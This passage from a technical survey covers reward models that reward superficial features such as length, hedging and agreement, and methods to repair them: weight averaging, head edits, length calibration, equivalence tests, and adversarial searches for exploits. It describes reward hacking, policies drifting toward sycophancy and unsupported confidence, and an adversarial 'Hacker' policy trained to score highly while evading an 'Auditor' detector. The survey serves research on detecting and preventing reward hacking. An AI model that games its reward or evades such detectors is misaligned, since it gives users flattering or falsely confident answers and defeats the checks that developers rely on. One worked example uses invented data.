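Merging also favors features that are easy to learn. Suppose every run learns to reward length, but only 60% of runs learn to recognize a subtle sign of quality that is equally strong. Length then counts 1.7 times as much as the sign of quality in the ensemble, and 2.8 times as much in the merged model. This situation is plausible, because Singhal and colleagues found that reward models learn length from the easy pairs while remaining uncertain about most of the others.

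In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested reward models on data in which a keyword was correlated with better answers. After PPO, the keyword's rate reached 100% with WARM, but at most 59% with InfoRM and 67% with RRM. However, InfoRM and RRM also improved the answers less than WARM did.

### Must models that can be merged use the same features?

Weight averaging could never combine models with different shortcuts if linear connection required the models to rely on the same features. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) studied a closely related question in image classifiers. It calls two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected, so a classifier that ignores the background is not similar to one that depends on it.

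"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" shows that if performance drops along the straight line between two models' weights, and reordering the hidden units can't prevent the drop, the models must use different mechanisms. One experiment compared a classifier trained on photographs with a small box whose position revealed the correct label to a classifier trained on the same photographs without the box. The first classifier relied on the box. The experiment found no straight path between the two classifiers without a drop in performance, but easily found a curved one.

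A drop proves that the models use different features, but the absence of a drop doesn't prove that they use the same ones. WARM's members may therefore differ somewhat even though they are linearly connected. A developer also can't use this result to tell whether a repair worked. If a repaired reward model is no longer linearly connected to the original, the repair has changed which features the model uses, but the change might not involve the shortcut.

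Lubana and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models often remain linearly connected to the pre-trained model, and that a pre-trained model's reliance on a shortcut can persist after fine-tuning on clean data. If a language model already associates confident wording with good answers, every reward model built from it could inherit that association.

### Spreading reliance over many shortcuts

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) makes the best case that averaging can reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. Lin, Tan and colleagues argue that models which rely on different shortcuts make different mistakes, so combining them weakens the effect of each shortcut.

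In their example, two classifiers have to recognize a dog with brown fur standing on grass. Both use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other the fur. In the training data, cows stood on grass and camels had brown fur.

| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that uses the background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Classifier that uses the fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

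Lin and colleagues studied an existing method that averages the weights of a pre-trained image classifier and a fine-tuned version of it. They found many cases where both classifiers were wrong but the merged one was right. Over five sets of unfamiliar images, the pre-trained classifier averaged 58.1% accuracy, the fine-tuned one 53.8%, and the merged one 63.0%. The two original classifiers relied on visibly different features, so this is also evidence that models can differ in their features and still merge well.

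Averaging can correct the two reward models' errors in the example only when there are at least three responses to choose from. With just two, if both models are wrong, both give the bad response the higher score, so it also has the higher average. Best-of-N sampling offers more responses, so a bad response that one model scores highest can get a lower score from the other. Benchmarks that compare pairs could therefore underestimate the benefit of averaging.

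For averaging to help, the models must also have learned different shortcuts. Lin and colleagues tested this with images of digits surrounded by 32 color patches, each of which matched the digit in training but usually not in the test. Two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8% in one version of the test, and averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 78.6%. With one color shortcut instead of 32, averaging helped little because both networks had learned the same shortcut.

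Suppose five reward models each give 0.3 points to a different shortcut. Averaging their scores cuts the bonus for each shortcut to 0.06 points. With $\beta = 0.1$, each shortcut then multiplies a response's odds by about 1.8 instead of 20. But a policy that combines all five shortcuts in one response still gets the full 0.3 points, so averaging makes the full bonus harder to find but doesn't remove it.

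Eisenstein and colleagues' results for length and lists look much more like the test with one color than the test with 32. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise concludes that ensembles and weight-averaged reward models handle unfamiliar data better but still have some exploitable blind spots.

### Checking the members before merging them

Testing each member on the same matched pairs shows a developer in advance whether averaging will weaken a particular shortcut. When an ensemble averages scores, its reward gap is exactly the average of its members' gaps. If five members score responses with lists 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 points higher, the ensemble will score them 0.3 points higher. Gaps with opposite signs partly cancel. This calculation is only approximate for merged weights, so the developer should also test the merged model. Members with larger reward scales count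 for more in either kind of average, so the developer should put all members on a common scale before averaging their scores.

When all the gaps have the same sign, the developer could make the members disagree on purpose, as with the five reward models described earlier, which were trained on data in which the longer response won from 20% to 80% of the time. If length were the only feature, they would give a longer response −1.39, −0.41, 0, 0.41 and 1.39 points, which average to zero. But a single reward model trained on evenly split data would also give zero, with a fifth of the training compute, and both approaches require someone to have identified the shortcut. Averaging is more useful when combined with rebalancing or an invariance penalty, since those methods can reduce an error that all the members share, and averaging can then reduce the errors that differ between members.

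## Editing a reward model that is already trained

Rebalancing, invariance penalties and weight averaging all require training a reward model again. Retraining may be too expensive, or impossible if another company trained the model and kept the preference data. A developer who knows which shortcut to remove can edit the finished model instead. Most edits need only some example responses and no further training of the reward model, so the developer can try an edit at several strengths or undo it.

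### Removing a direction

In most reward models, a language model first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers called the hidden state, $h$. A final layer, the reward head, then computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant, $r = w^\top h + b$. If a feature such as length corresponds to one direction in the space of hidden states, a developer can find that direction and stop the score from depending on it.

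Fein and colleagues find the direction from two sets of responses, one with the feature and one without. They average the hidden states in each set, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one:

$$p = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\|\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}\|}, \qquad h_{\text{edited}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

The second formula, a null-space projection, subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along $p$. With a linear reward head, this is equivalent to changing the head's weights to $w - \alpha\,(w^\top p)\,p$, which multiplies the weight along $p$ by $1-\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the reward's dependence on $p$, a smaller value weakens it, and a larger value reverses it.

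The edit works well only if the examples isolate the shortcut. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, quality and length, and the head gives 2 points per unit of quality and 0.5 per unit of length. Matched pairs that differ only in length give the direction $p = (0, 1)$, and the edit leaves 2 points for quality and none for length. But if the long examples are also somewhat better than the short ones, the direction might be $p = (0.6, 0.8)$. The edit then leaves 1.04 points for quality and −0.78 for length, so the reward model loses about half of its sensitivity to quality and becomes biased against long answers.

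Edits also change the scale of the rewards. When Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction from the Skywork Qwen 8B model, its accuracy on *RewardBench 2* rose slightly, from 85.4% to 86.0%, but the chosen response's average lead in reward fell from 10.7 points to 7.6. If all reward gaps shrank in proportion, training a policy on the edited model would be like raising the KL coefficient $\beta$ by 40%. Developers should rescale the rewards before comparing policies, because they could otherwise mistake weaker optimization for a successful repair.

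### Length and hedging

For the length edit, Fein and colleagues contrasted the concise and verbose correct solutions from their test on school mathematics problems. The edit helped most where a reward model had penalized verbosity. It raised the rate at which the Allen Institute model scored the verbose correct solution above a wrong one from 56.2% to 75.5%, while the model's accuracy with concise solutions stayed at about 82%. The old DeBERTa model's accuracy with verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. That model had never done better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, so it had no other basis for choosing the correct solution once the edit removed the shortcut.

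Average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit. Fein and colleagues conclude that the edits do no significant harm, but their test allowed a loss of up to five points, as large as the spread among the five leading reward models.

The hedging edit used the same answers with and without a hedge, and it recovered almost all the accuracy that the five models had lost when the correct answer was hedged. The edited models also treated hedges more sensibly. On a test of academic knowledge, the Skywork Llama 8B model had preferred the plain version of a correct answer to the hedged one about 99% of the time, whether or not it got the question right. After the edit, it preferred the plain version on 65% of the questions it got right and 34% of those it got wrong. Scoring the hedged version higher on about a third of the questions it got right is a mild overcorrection.

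The best editing strength differs between models. In a related test, Fein and colleagues appended a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer. They then measured the correlation between the confidence level the reward model preferred and whether it could identify the correct answer. Full strength raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 8B, where half strength left it about the same. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the correlation was close to zero for both models.

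Fein and colleagues also tested the length edit on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. They estimated new directions by contrasting the longest and shortest of 64 responses to each of 293 prompts. The edited models then picked the best of 64 responses to each of 512 other prompts. The average size of the within-prompt correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the five models, the edited version's picks beat the original's in a length-controlled comparison, but three of those four win rates were below 52%.

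The exception was the Allen Institute model, whose win rate was 46.2% even though its correlation with length moved closer to zero. These directions came from natural responses, which differ in quality as well as length, so the edit may have removed some of the model's sensitivity to quality, as in the two-coordinate example.

With 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from the DeBERTa model, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four reward models had almost no length bias on these problems, and their accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

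### Why sycophancy resisted the same edit

Fein and colleagues found a direction for agreement by contrasting answers that matched the user's suggestion with answers that didn't. Removing it usually made the reward models agree with wrong users less often, but it also made them agree with correct users less often. On the academic test, the Allen Institute model's rate of agreement with wrong users fell from 50% to 36% on questions it otherwise got right. Its rate of agreement with correct users fell from 83% to 37% on questions it otherwise got wrong. On mathematics problems, agreement with wrong users rose from 76% to 89%, and agreement with correct users fell from 96% to 28%.

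The edit reduces the reward for agreeing with the user by the same amount whether the user is right or wrong. A good repair would reduce it only when the user is wrong, which would require a direction in the model's hidden states that distinguishes the two cases. Fein and colleagues looked for one by training a linear classifier on the hidden states, removing the direction it used, and training another. The table gives the range of the classifier's AUC across the five reward models. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random example from one case above a random example from the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

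| What the classifier separates | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose and concise answers | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged and plain answers | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Positions of the chosen option | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Agreement with wrong and with right users | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Writing styles of different language models | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

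Fein and colleagues divide biases into two groups. A linear edit can largely fix the low-complexity biases, which are length, hedging and position, but not the high-complexity ones, which are sycophancy and model style.

However, the classifier's task is harder in the sycophancy row than in the length row. It has to separate good agreement from bad, but for length it only has to separate long from short. The equivalent length task would be to separate useful detail from padding, and a linear classifier might fail at that too. Removing the length direction seems harmless on the mathematics problems because readers don't need the extra text in the verbose solutions. On prompts where a longer answer is better, it could do the same kind of damage as removing the agreement direction. So whether a feature can be removed without damage probably depends as much on whether it carries information in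 the test as on how the reward model represents it.

### Subtracting a length curve

A developer who can see only a reward model's scores can still correct them for length. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang and colleagues (2024) assume that the score is a sum of an unbiased reward and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + c(|y|)$$

If the unbiased reward doesn't depend on length on average, the average score at each length traces out the curve $c$. Locally weighted regression estimates this curve by fitting a separate line around each length, giving the most weight to responses of nearly the same length. The corrected reward is the original score minus the value of $c$ at the response's length. Unlike a fixed penalty per word, the curve can capture a bias that levels off or reverses as responses get longer.

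The weakness is in fitting one curve to responses from many prompts. Suppose three answers to one prompt have 100, 200 and 300 words and all score 4, while three answers to another have 300, 400 and 500 words and all score 10. The reward model has no length bias, since extra words never change the score within a prompt. But a straight line fitted to all six points rises by 1.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line removes the correlation between length and score across the six answers, but it also lowers scores within each prompt by 1.8 points for every extra 100 words, so best-of-N sampling would always pick the shortest answer.

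Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern when they re-tested the method on the same five reward models and the same best-of-64 task. The average size of the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but within prompts, all four newer models ended with negative correlations, three of them larger in size than before the correction. In the table, a win rate above 50% means the corrected model picked better answers than the original.

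| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | After projection | After length curve | Win rate, projection | Win rate, length curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.01 | +0.05 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| Allen Institute (Llama 8B) | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork (Llama 8B) | +0.13 | +0.09 | −0.07 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork (Qwen 8B) | +0.07 | +0.03 | −0.14 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
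| Skywork (Qwen 0.6B) | +0.09 | +0.04 | −0.23 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

On the mathematics problems, the error went in the opposite direction. All five models ended with positive within-prompt correlations, and the Allen Institute model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. This is probably because harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, so the pooled curve slopes downward and subtracting it rewards length.

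Fein and Lamparth are lead authors of both papers, so the re-test comes from the developers of a competing method. But Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, who have no stake in the projection, also found a reversal. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), they applied the length curve to two other open reward models and tested them on *RM-Bench*. The accuracy of FsfairX, built on Llama 3 8B, fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on the easy set and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on the hard set. The model had favored elaborate answers and now penalized them, while its overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. GRM, built on Gemma 2 2B, came close to the ideal result with the same method, scoring 69.5% on the easy set and 67.0% on the hard set. A developer can't tell in advance which outcome to expect.

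As with correlation penalties, subtracting each prompt's averages first would solve this problem. But it requires several responses to each prompt, and the curve would still include any real advantage of longer answers.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* presents **FiMi-RM**, a variant that requires training. It trains an ordinary reward model, then trains a small network to learn how reward varies with length, and uses that relationship to correct the reward model in further training. The network can learn a curve of almost any shape, but this flexibility doesn't help if the curve mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers. The developer also has to train the reward model again, which loses the main advantage of editing.

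### Editing against known exploits

*HARVE*, the paper that introduced RewardHackBench, also proposes an edit of the reward head. Liu and colleagues pick the three or four kinds of flaw on which a reward model does worst, such as fake authority or removed caveats. For each kind, they take the training pairs in which the model scored the flawed answer higher and average the differences between the hidden states of the flawed and good answers. This gives one direction per kind of flaw. If $P$ projects onto the space that these directions span, the new head is

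$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

It matters that the directions are estimated using only the pairs that fooled the model. Directions estimated from all pairs were on average unrelated to what the reward head rewards, with a cosine similarity of −0.05, compared with 0.24 when only the pairs that fooled the model were used.

The edit raised accuracy on the targeted flaws from 62.3% to 86.2%, averaged over eight reward models. Fine-tuning on the same examples mixed with general preference data reached 69.6%. On the remaining flaws, fine-tuning did slightly better than the edit (82.1% against 80.9%), and the original models scored 79.9%. The edit lowered accuracy on these flaws in three of the eight models, by at most 1.9 points.

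The chosen strengths ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, so every edit not only removed the reward for the targeted directions but penalized them. At 2.5, used for RM-Mistral-7B, the penalty is one and a half times as strong as the original reward. A penalty may be right for missing steps in an argument, which are faults. It is riskier where the direction includes style, and the HARVE directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with a direction that separates long, polished answers from short ones.

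The elaborate answer is always wrong in the hard set of *RM-Bench*, so results there can't show whether the edits overcorrect. Average accuracy rose from 56.4% to 61.7%, and nearly half of the gain came from RM-Mistral-7B. Liu and colleagues also considered *RM-Bench* scores when they chose the edit strengths, so the benchmark isn't an independent test. For one 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on chat doubled from 32% to 64%, while accuracy on mathematics fell from 36% to 29%. Liu and colleagues didn't use the edited models to select responses or train policies.

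### Choosing the edits automatically

Shortcuts that matter on one set of prompts may not matter on another. In *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a developer prepares edits for seven features in advance: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. The method then chooses which of these edits to use for each new dataset.

A small encoder first learns to measure each feature from the hidden states, using natural differences between responses and, for most features, deliberate rewrites. The direction for a feature is its covariance with the hidden state, and the edit is again a projection of the reward head. For each feature, the method picks the edit strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than two points. Given a new dataset, it ranks the features by how strongly the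 reward varies with them and by how much each edit would change the scores, then applies up to four edits. This step needs responses and scores but no preference labels.

Liu and colleagues compared the edits with a version of RRM, which uses responses from other prompts. They used it to fine-tune reward models that were already trained, rather than to train new ones. The table shows average accuracy over five reward models.

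| Test | Original | RRM fine-tuning | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RM-Bench*, hard set | 52.5% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The largest gain is on Arena-StyleConflict, the test least able to detect overcorrection. In each of its 1,000 pairs, people preferred the shorter response, and the longer one had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always picked the shorter response would therefore score 100%. For one model, the length edit selected on this test had a strength of 1.5, which goes beyond removing the dependence on length. Liu and colleagues don't report results on *RM-Bench*'s easy set, where a reversed shortcut would lower the score. On JudgeBiasBench, a set of tests for seven superficial biases, RRM did better than the edits on two of the five models.

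An edit may also not remove exactly the feature it is named after. The encoder's measurements had an average correlation of only 0.55 with the features they were meant to track. For one model, the sycophancy edit ranked first on *RM-Bench*, which varies style rather than agreement with the user, so that edit probably removes something broader than sycophancy.

BiasReducer has better downstream evidence than the other head edits. Liu and colleagues trained one policy with the original RM-Mistral-7B and another with the edited version. They trained both using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged both policies' answers to 100 new prompts.

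| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The edit prevented most of the growth in length, and quality was at least as good. The sycophancy figures are based on only a handful of answers. The judge also counted agreement only when the user was wrong or the flattery was unwarranted, so a policy that had stopped agreeing with users who were right would have scored as an improvement. Given what happened when Fein and colleagues removed agreement, the most important thing to test is whether the policy still agrees with users who are right.

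### Overwriting individual neurons

Shinoda and colleagues edit the reward model at the finer scale of individual neurons. They measure five features: length, number of paragraphs, bold type, exclamation marks, and the share of the response's words that also appear in the prompt. Using 500 examples, they find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature, positively or negatively. When the reward model scores a new response, they replace each of these neurons' activity with its median over the 500 examples. Most of these neurons are in the early layers, which suggests that the model detects the features before it processes much of the meaning.

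The edit changes the reward models only slightly, perhaps too little to count as a repair. In GRM it overwrites 1.7% of the neurons. Accuracy on the hard set of *RM-Bench* rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, while accuracy on the easy set fell by half a percentage point. In FsfairX it overwrites less than 0.1% of the neurons, and hard-set accuracy fell slightly. When FsfairX labelled new preference data, it chose the longer response about 63% of the time with or without the edit.

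Policies trained with DPO on labels from the edited models still improved somewhat. With GRM's labels, Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 37.5% to 41.9%, and its ordinary win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%, while its answers stayed the same length. In all four combinations of policy and reward model, a penalty of 0.001 points per character led to higher length-controlled win rates than the neuron edit, but lower ordinary win rates.

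### What happened to the untargeted features

An edit aimed at one feature leaves the reward for other features in place, and few of these studies looked at them.

| Edit | Untargeted features checked |
|---|---|
| Projection | None, only accuracy and win rates |
| Length curve, best-of-64 re-test | None, only accuracy and win rates |
| Length curve, tests on GRM and FsfairX | Paragraphs, bold type, exclamation marks, overlap with the prompt |
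| HARVE | The nine or ten other kinds of flaw in RewardHackBench |
| BiasReducer | None outside its seven features |
| Neuron edit | None outside its five features, though truthfulness rose slightly in three of four policies |

The tests on GRM and FsfairX give one possible sign of replacement. Shinoda and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B with DPO and counted features in its answers. With labels from the original GRM, the policy used 0.50 exclamation marks per answer. Correcting the labels with a length curve shortened the answers by 6% but raised the exclamation mark count to 0.62, and the penalty per character raised it to 0.66. However, the corrected labels favored exclamation marks slightly less than the original ones, and the count didn't rise with FsfairX, so the increase may be due to chance.

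The most important missing result is whether the BiasReducer policies express unsupported confidence. Liu and colleagues instructed their judge to flag it, but they report only its ratings of quality, verbosity and sycophancy. Reward models tend to penalize hedges, and pressure to write less also pushes a policy to drop them, because hedges add words.

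## Deciding that a shortcut is gone, and checking again in use

Once a developer has measured a repaired reward model and optimized policies against it, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough. They need a pass mark for each test, set before the results come in, and enough data to tell a pass from a fail.

### Why "no significant bias" proves little

Suppose a repaired reward model prefers the longer response in 58 of 100 matched pairs. A significance test gives a p-value of 0.11, so the developer can truthfully report no statistically significant length bias. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 68%, so the model may still strongly prefer longer responses. If the true rate were 55%, a test with 100 pairs would miss the bias more than four times in five. Using fewer pairs would make the developer even more likely to find no significant bias.

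An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the developer, who starts from the assumption that the bias is at least as large as some margin and has to refute it. With $p$ for the true preference rate and a margin of three percentage points, the hypotheses are

$$H_0: |p - 0.5| \ge 0.03 \qquad\qquad H_1: |p - 0.5| < 0.03$$

The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), one against rates of 53% or more and one against rates of 47% or less, each with a 5% risk of error. The reward model passes both when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 47% and 53%.

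With $n$ independent pairs and a rate near 50%, the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, and the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the observed rate. The observed rate itself will also miss the true one by chance. If an unbiased model is to pass 90% of the time, the test has to tolerate a miss of another 1.645 standard errors, because 5% of results fall beyond that distance on each side. The margin must cover both:

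$$0.03 = (1.645 + 1.645)\,\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 0.25\left(\frac{3.29}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}006$$

Zarathu's online calculator, *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion*, uses the same formula. It is easy to mistakenly use 1.28 instead of the second 1.645, as one would for a one-sided test. That gives 2,380 pairs, and an unbiased model would then pass only 80% of the time. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) makes this mistake in tables meant for 80% power, so its sample sizes give about 60%.

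With 3,000 pairs, a model passes about 70% of the time if its true rate is 51%, about 29% of the time if it is 52%, and only 5% of the time if it is 53%. The number of pairs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a margin of five points needs about 1,100 pairs and a margin of one point needs 27,000.

Published tests are usually smaller. Hahm and colleagues used 1,000 prompts to test a reward model for a planted keyword and found that it preferred the version with the keyword 76.9% of the time. This many prompts were more than enough to detect such a large bias, but an unbiased model tested on 1,000 pairs would meet the three-point standard only 20% of the time. No model could meet it with 100 pairs, because the interval would be wider than the permitted range.

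The pairs must also be independent. Ten rewrites of each of 300 responses make 3,000 pairs, but if results for the same response have a correlation of 0.1, the pairs provide only about as much information as 1,600 independent ones.

Testing several features makes a good model more likely to fail at least one test by chance. With five features and 90% power for each, it would pass all five only 59% of the time if the results were independent. Raising that rate to 90% takes about 4,400 pairs per feature. Testing more features doesn't make a biased model more likely to pass, since it has to pass every test.

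### Choosing the margin

Researchers in other areas justify their margins in different ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses three points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because raters typically disagree by more than that. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, uses ten percentage points. Four models had significantly different accuracy in the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, and all four passed as equivalent. A ten-point margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but a reward model could pass with a 58% preference for long answers.

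A better margin for a reward model is based on how much the error would change the policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, a developer who can tolerate a 1.5-fold increase in the optimal policy's odds of giving a long answer can allow an average gap of $0.1 \log 1.5 \approx 0.04$ points. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, an equivalence test with this margin needs about 1,700 pairs.

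The average score gap is worth testing as well as the preference rate, because the rate can be 50% even when the reward model favors length on average. If a model scores the shorter response 0.1 points higher in half the pairs and the longer one 0.5 points higher in the other half, the preference rate is 50%, but the average gap is 0.2 points in favor of length, enough to multiply the odds by seven.

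A target of 50% is right only if the two versions are equally good. If the feature is partly informative, the model should prefer the version with the feature as often as people do on the same pairs. The required sample size depends on how often the model and people disagree. At the 39.4% disagreement that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, a margin of three percentage points requires about 4,700 pairs, all with human judgements. The developer also needs a limit on disagreement over individual pairs, because the overall rates can match even when the model and people disagree on many pairs.

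The claim that a repair did not harm general accuracy is an equivalence claim too. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons between a language model and its compressed copy. The two had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they answered different questions correctly. Of 16 published claims that compression did little or no harm, none had a margin stated in advance. Developers who edit reward models could make the same mistake when they report that a benchmark score barely changed.

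A margin chosen after the results are in supports a weaker conclusion. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin at which its data would have passed, and uses it only to rule out larger effects, not to claim equivalence. When that margin is too large to be useful, the paper calls the result inconclusive. Developers should also allow for an inconclusive verdict, in addition to deciding that the shortcut is gone or still present, and collect new pairs when they reach it.

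### One length repair, accepted and rejected

The data in this example are invented. A developer has a reward model that overvalues length and repairs it in two ways, each of which adds training pairs.

For version A, a language model lengthens answers without adding content, and a person checks a sample of the rewrites. The developer labels each pair of original and rewrite a tie. For version B, the language model shortens answers, and the developer labels the shorter answer in each pair the winner, adding pairs until the preference for length disappears. Nobody notices that the language model often shortens an answer by deleting its hedges.

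The developer sets the requirements before testing and starts with the tests that need the fewest resources. The two versions in each matched pair have the same hedges and content, and people rated them equally good. Human ratings of natural answers have a within-prompt correlation of 0.05 with length, so the second test's target is 0.05. For the last two tests, the developer briefly trains two policies from different companies against each reward model, and judges compare each policy's answers with those it gave before training.

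| Test | Requirement | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the longer of 3,000 matched pairs | 90% interval within 47–53% | 61.0% | 50.6% | 49.5% |
| Within-prompt correlation with length | 0.00 to 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Best-of-256: length compared with a random answer | Within 10% | +30% | +7% | +4% |
| Best-of-N: quality rating at N = 4, 16, 64 and 256 | Never falls | 6.3, 6.4, 6.3, 6.0 | 6.4, 6.6, 6.7, 6.8 | 6.4, 6.6, 6.7, 6.8 |
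| Short policy training: change in length | Within 10% | +45% | +8% | +3% |
| Short policy training: judges prefer the new policy | At least 55% | 57% | 62% | 63% |

Both repairs pass everything so far. On matched pairs, their 90% intervals are 49.1–52.1% and 48.0–51.0%. If anything, version B looks slightly better.

Raising N in steps matters because damage may appear only at larger values. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used an open reward model to select answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512, so a developer who had stopped near the peak would have seen only improvement.

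The last step is to measure untargeted features in the trained policies' answers. The developer has decided that none may get worse by more than five points compared with the policy trained on the original reward model.

| In the trained policy's answers | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a list | 34% | 35% | 36% |
| Agrees with a wrong user | 30% | 29% | 31% |
| Agrees with a right user | 88% | 88% | 87% |
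| Gives a wrong answer without a hedge | 41% | 42% | 58% |
| Answers factual questions correctly | 56% | 57% | 49% |

Version B fails because its extra training pairs taught the reward model to prefer answers without hedges, and the policy learned to sound sure. The matched pairs couldn't reveal this because both versions of each answer had the same hedges. The judges missed it too, since they weren't checking facts and liked short, confident answers. Lamparth and colleagues produced a real case of this problem, called reward bias substitution, by training a policy with a length penalty.

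For the last step, comparing two policies within a five-point margin takes about 2,200 answers from each if the feature occurs about half the time. The row on unhedged wrong answers includes only wrong answers, so it requires nearly 5,000 questions at the original policy's accuracy. A developer should also train each policy several times with different random seeds, because chance effects in a single training run can influence all of its answers.

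Version A passes. The developer can conclude at most that the tests found no exploitable reliance on length, and no harmful shift in the other named features, beyond the stated margins, for these two policies and up to this amount of optimization. The reward model may still have shortcuts. Lamparth and colleagues say such a test can certify at most "no substitution within the measured panel."

### Searching for exploits outside the list

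A developer can look beyond the named features by training a policy to find answers that the reward model overrates. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, do this with a method called Adv-RM. It needs a second reward model, $R_2$, to stand in for true quality while the adversarial policy attacks the first, $R_1$. The policy's reward for a response is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

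Here $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to ordinary answers to the prompt, and $C$ is a constant that makes the second case always worse than the first. The policy is therefore rewarded for a low score under $R_2$ only if its answer beats an ordinary one under $R_1$. When $\lambda$ is 8 or more, most of the pressure is toward answers that score very low under $R_2$.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Human annotators compared 50 adversarial answers per model with ordinary answers that the reward model had scored lower. They judged the adversarial answer worse in 100% of cases for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for Nvidia's 70-billion model and 79% for its 340-billion model. Optimizing a policy for three times the usual number of steps produced such failures 18% to 24% of the time.

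Each model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model rewarded answers without punctuation. Few developers would have thought to test for any of these.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs in which an ordinary answer beats an adversarial one, retrained from scratch, and attacked the new model. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training, although in the synthetic experiments their best quality was only slightly higher. RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Adding more adversarial pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the pairs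 were too similar to one another. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

A failed Adv-RM attack is weak evidence of safety, because the method can find only errors on which its two reward models disagree. If both overrate long answers, nothing steers the search toward them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second reward model with an Auditor, a classifier trained to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal representations. The attacking policy, called the Hacker, is trained to get high scores without being flagged by the Auditor.

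In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary PPO raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 34.1% to 67.6%. Retraining the reward model with Adv-RM lowered this to 47.6%, and retraining it on the Hacker's answers lowered it to 43.1%. Keeping the original reward model and reducing the reward whenever the Auditor flagged a likely exploit gave the lowest rate of the three methods, 36.4%. This protects the policy but leaves the shortcut in the reward model, so anyone who later uses the reward model without the Auditor is exposed to it again.

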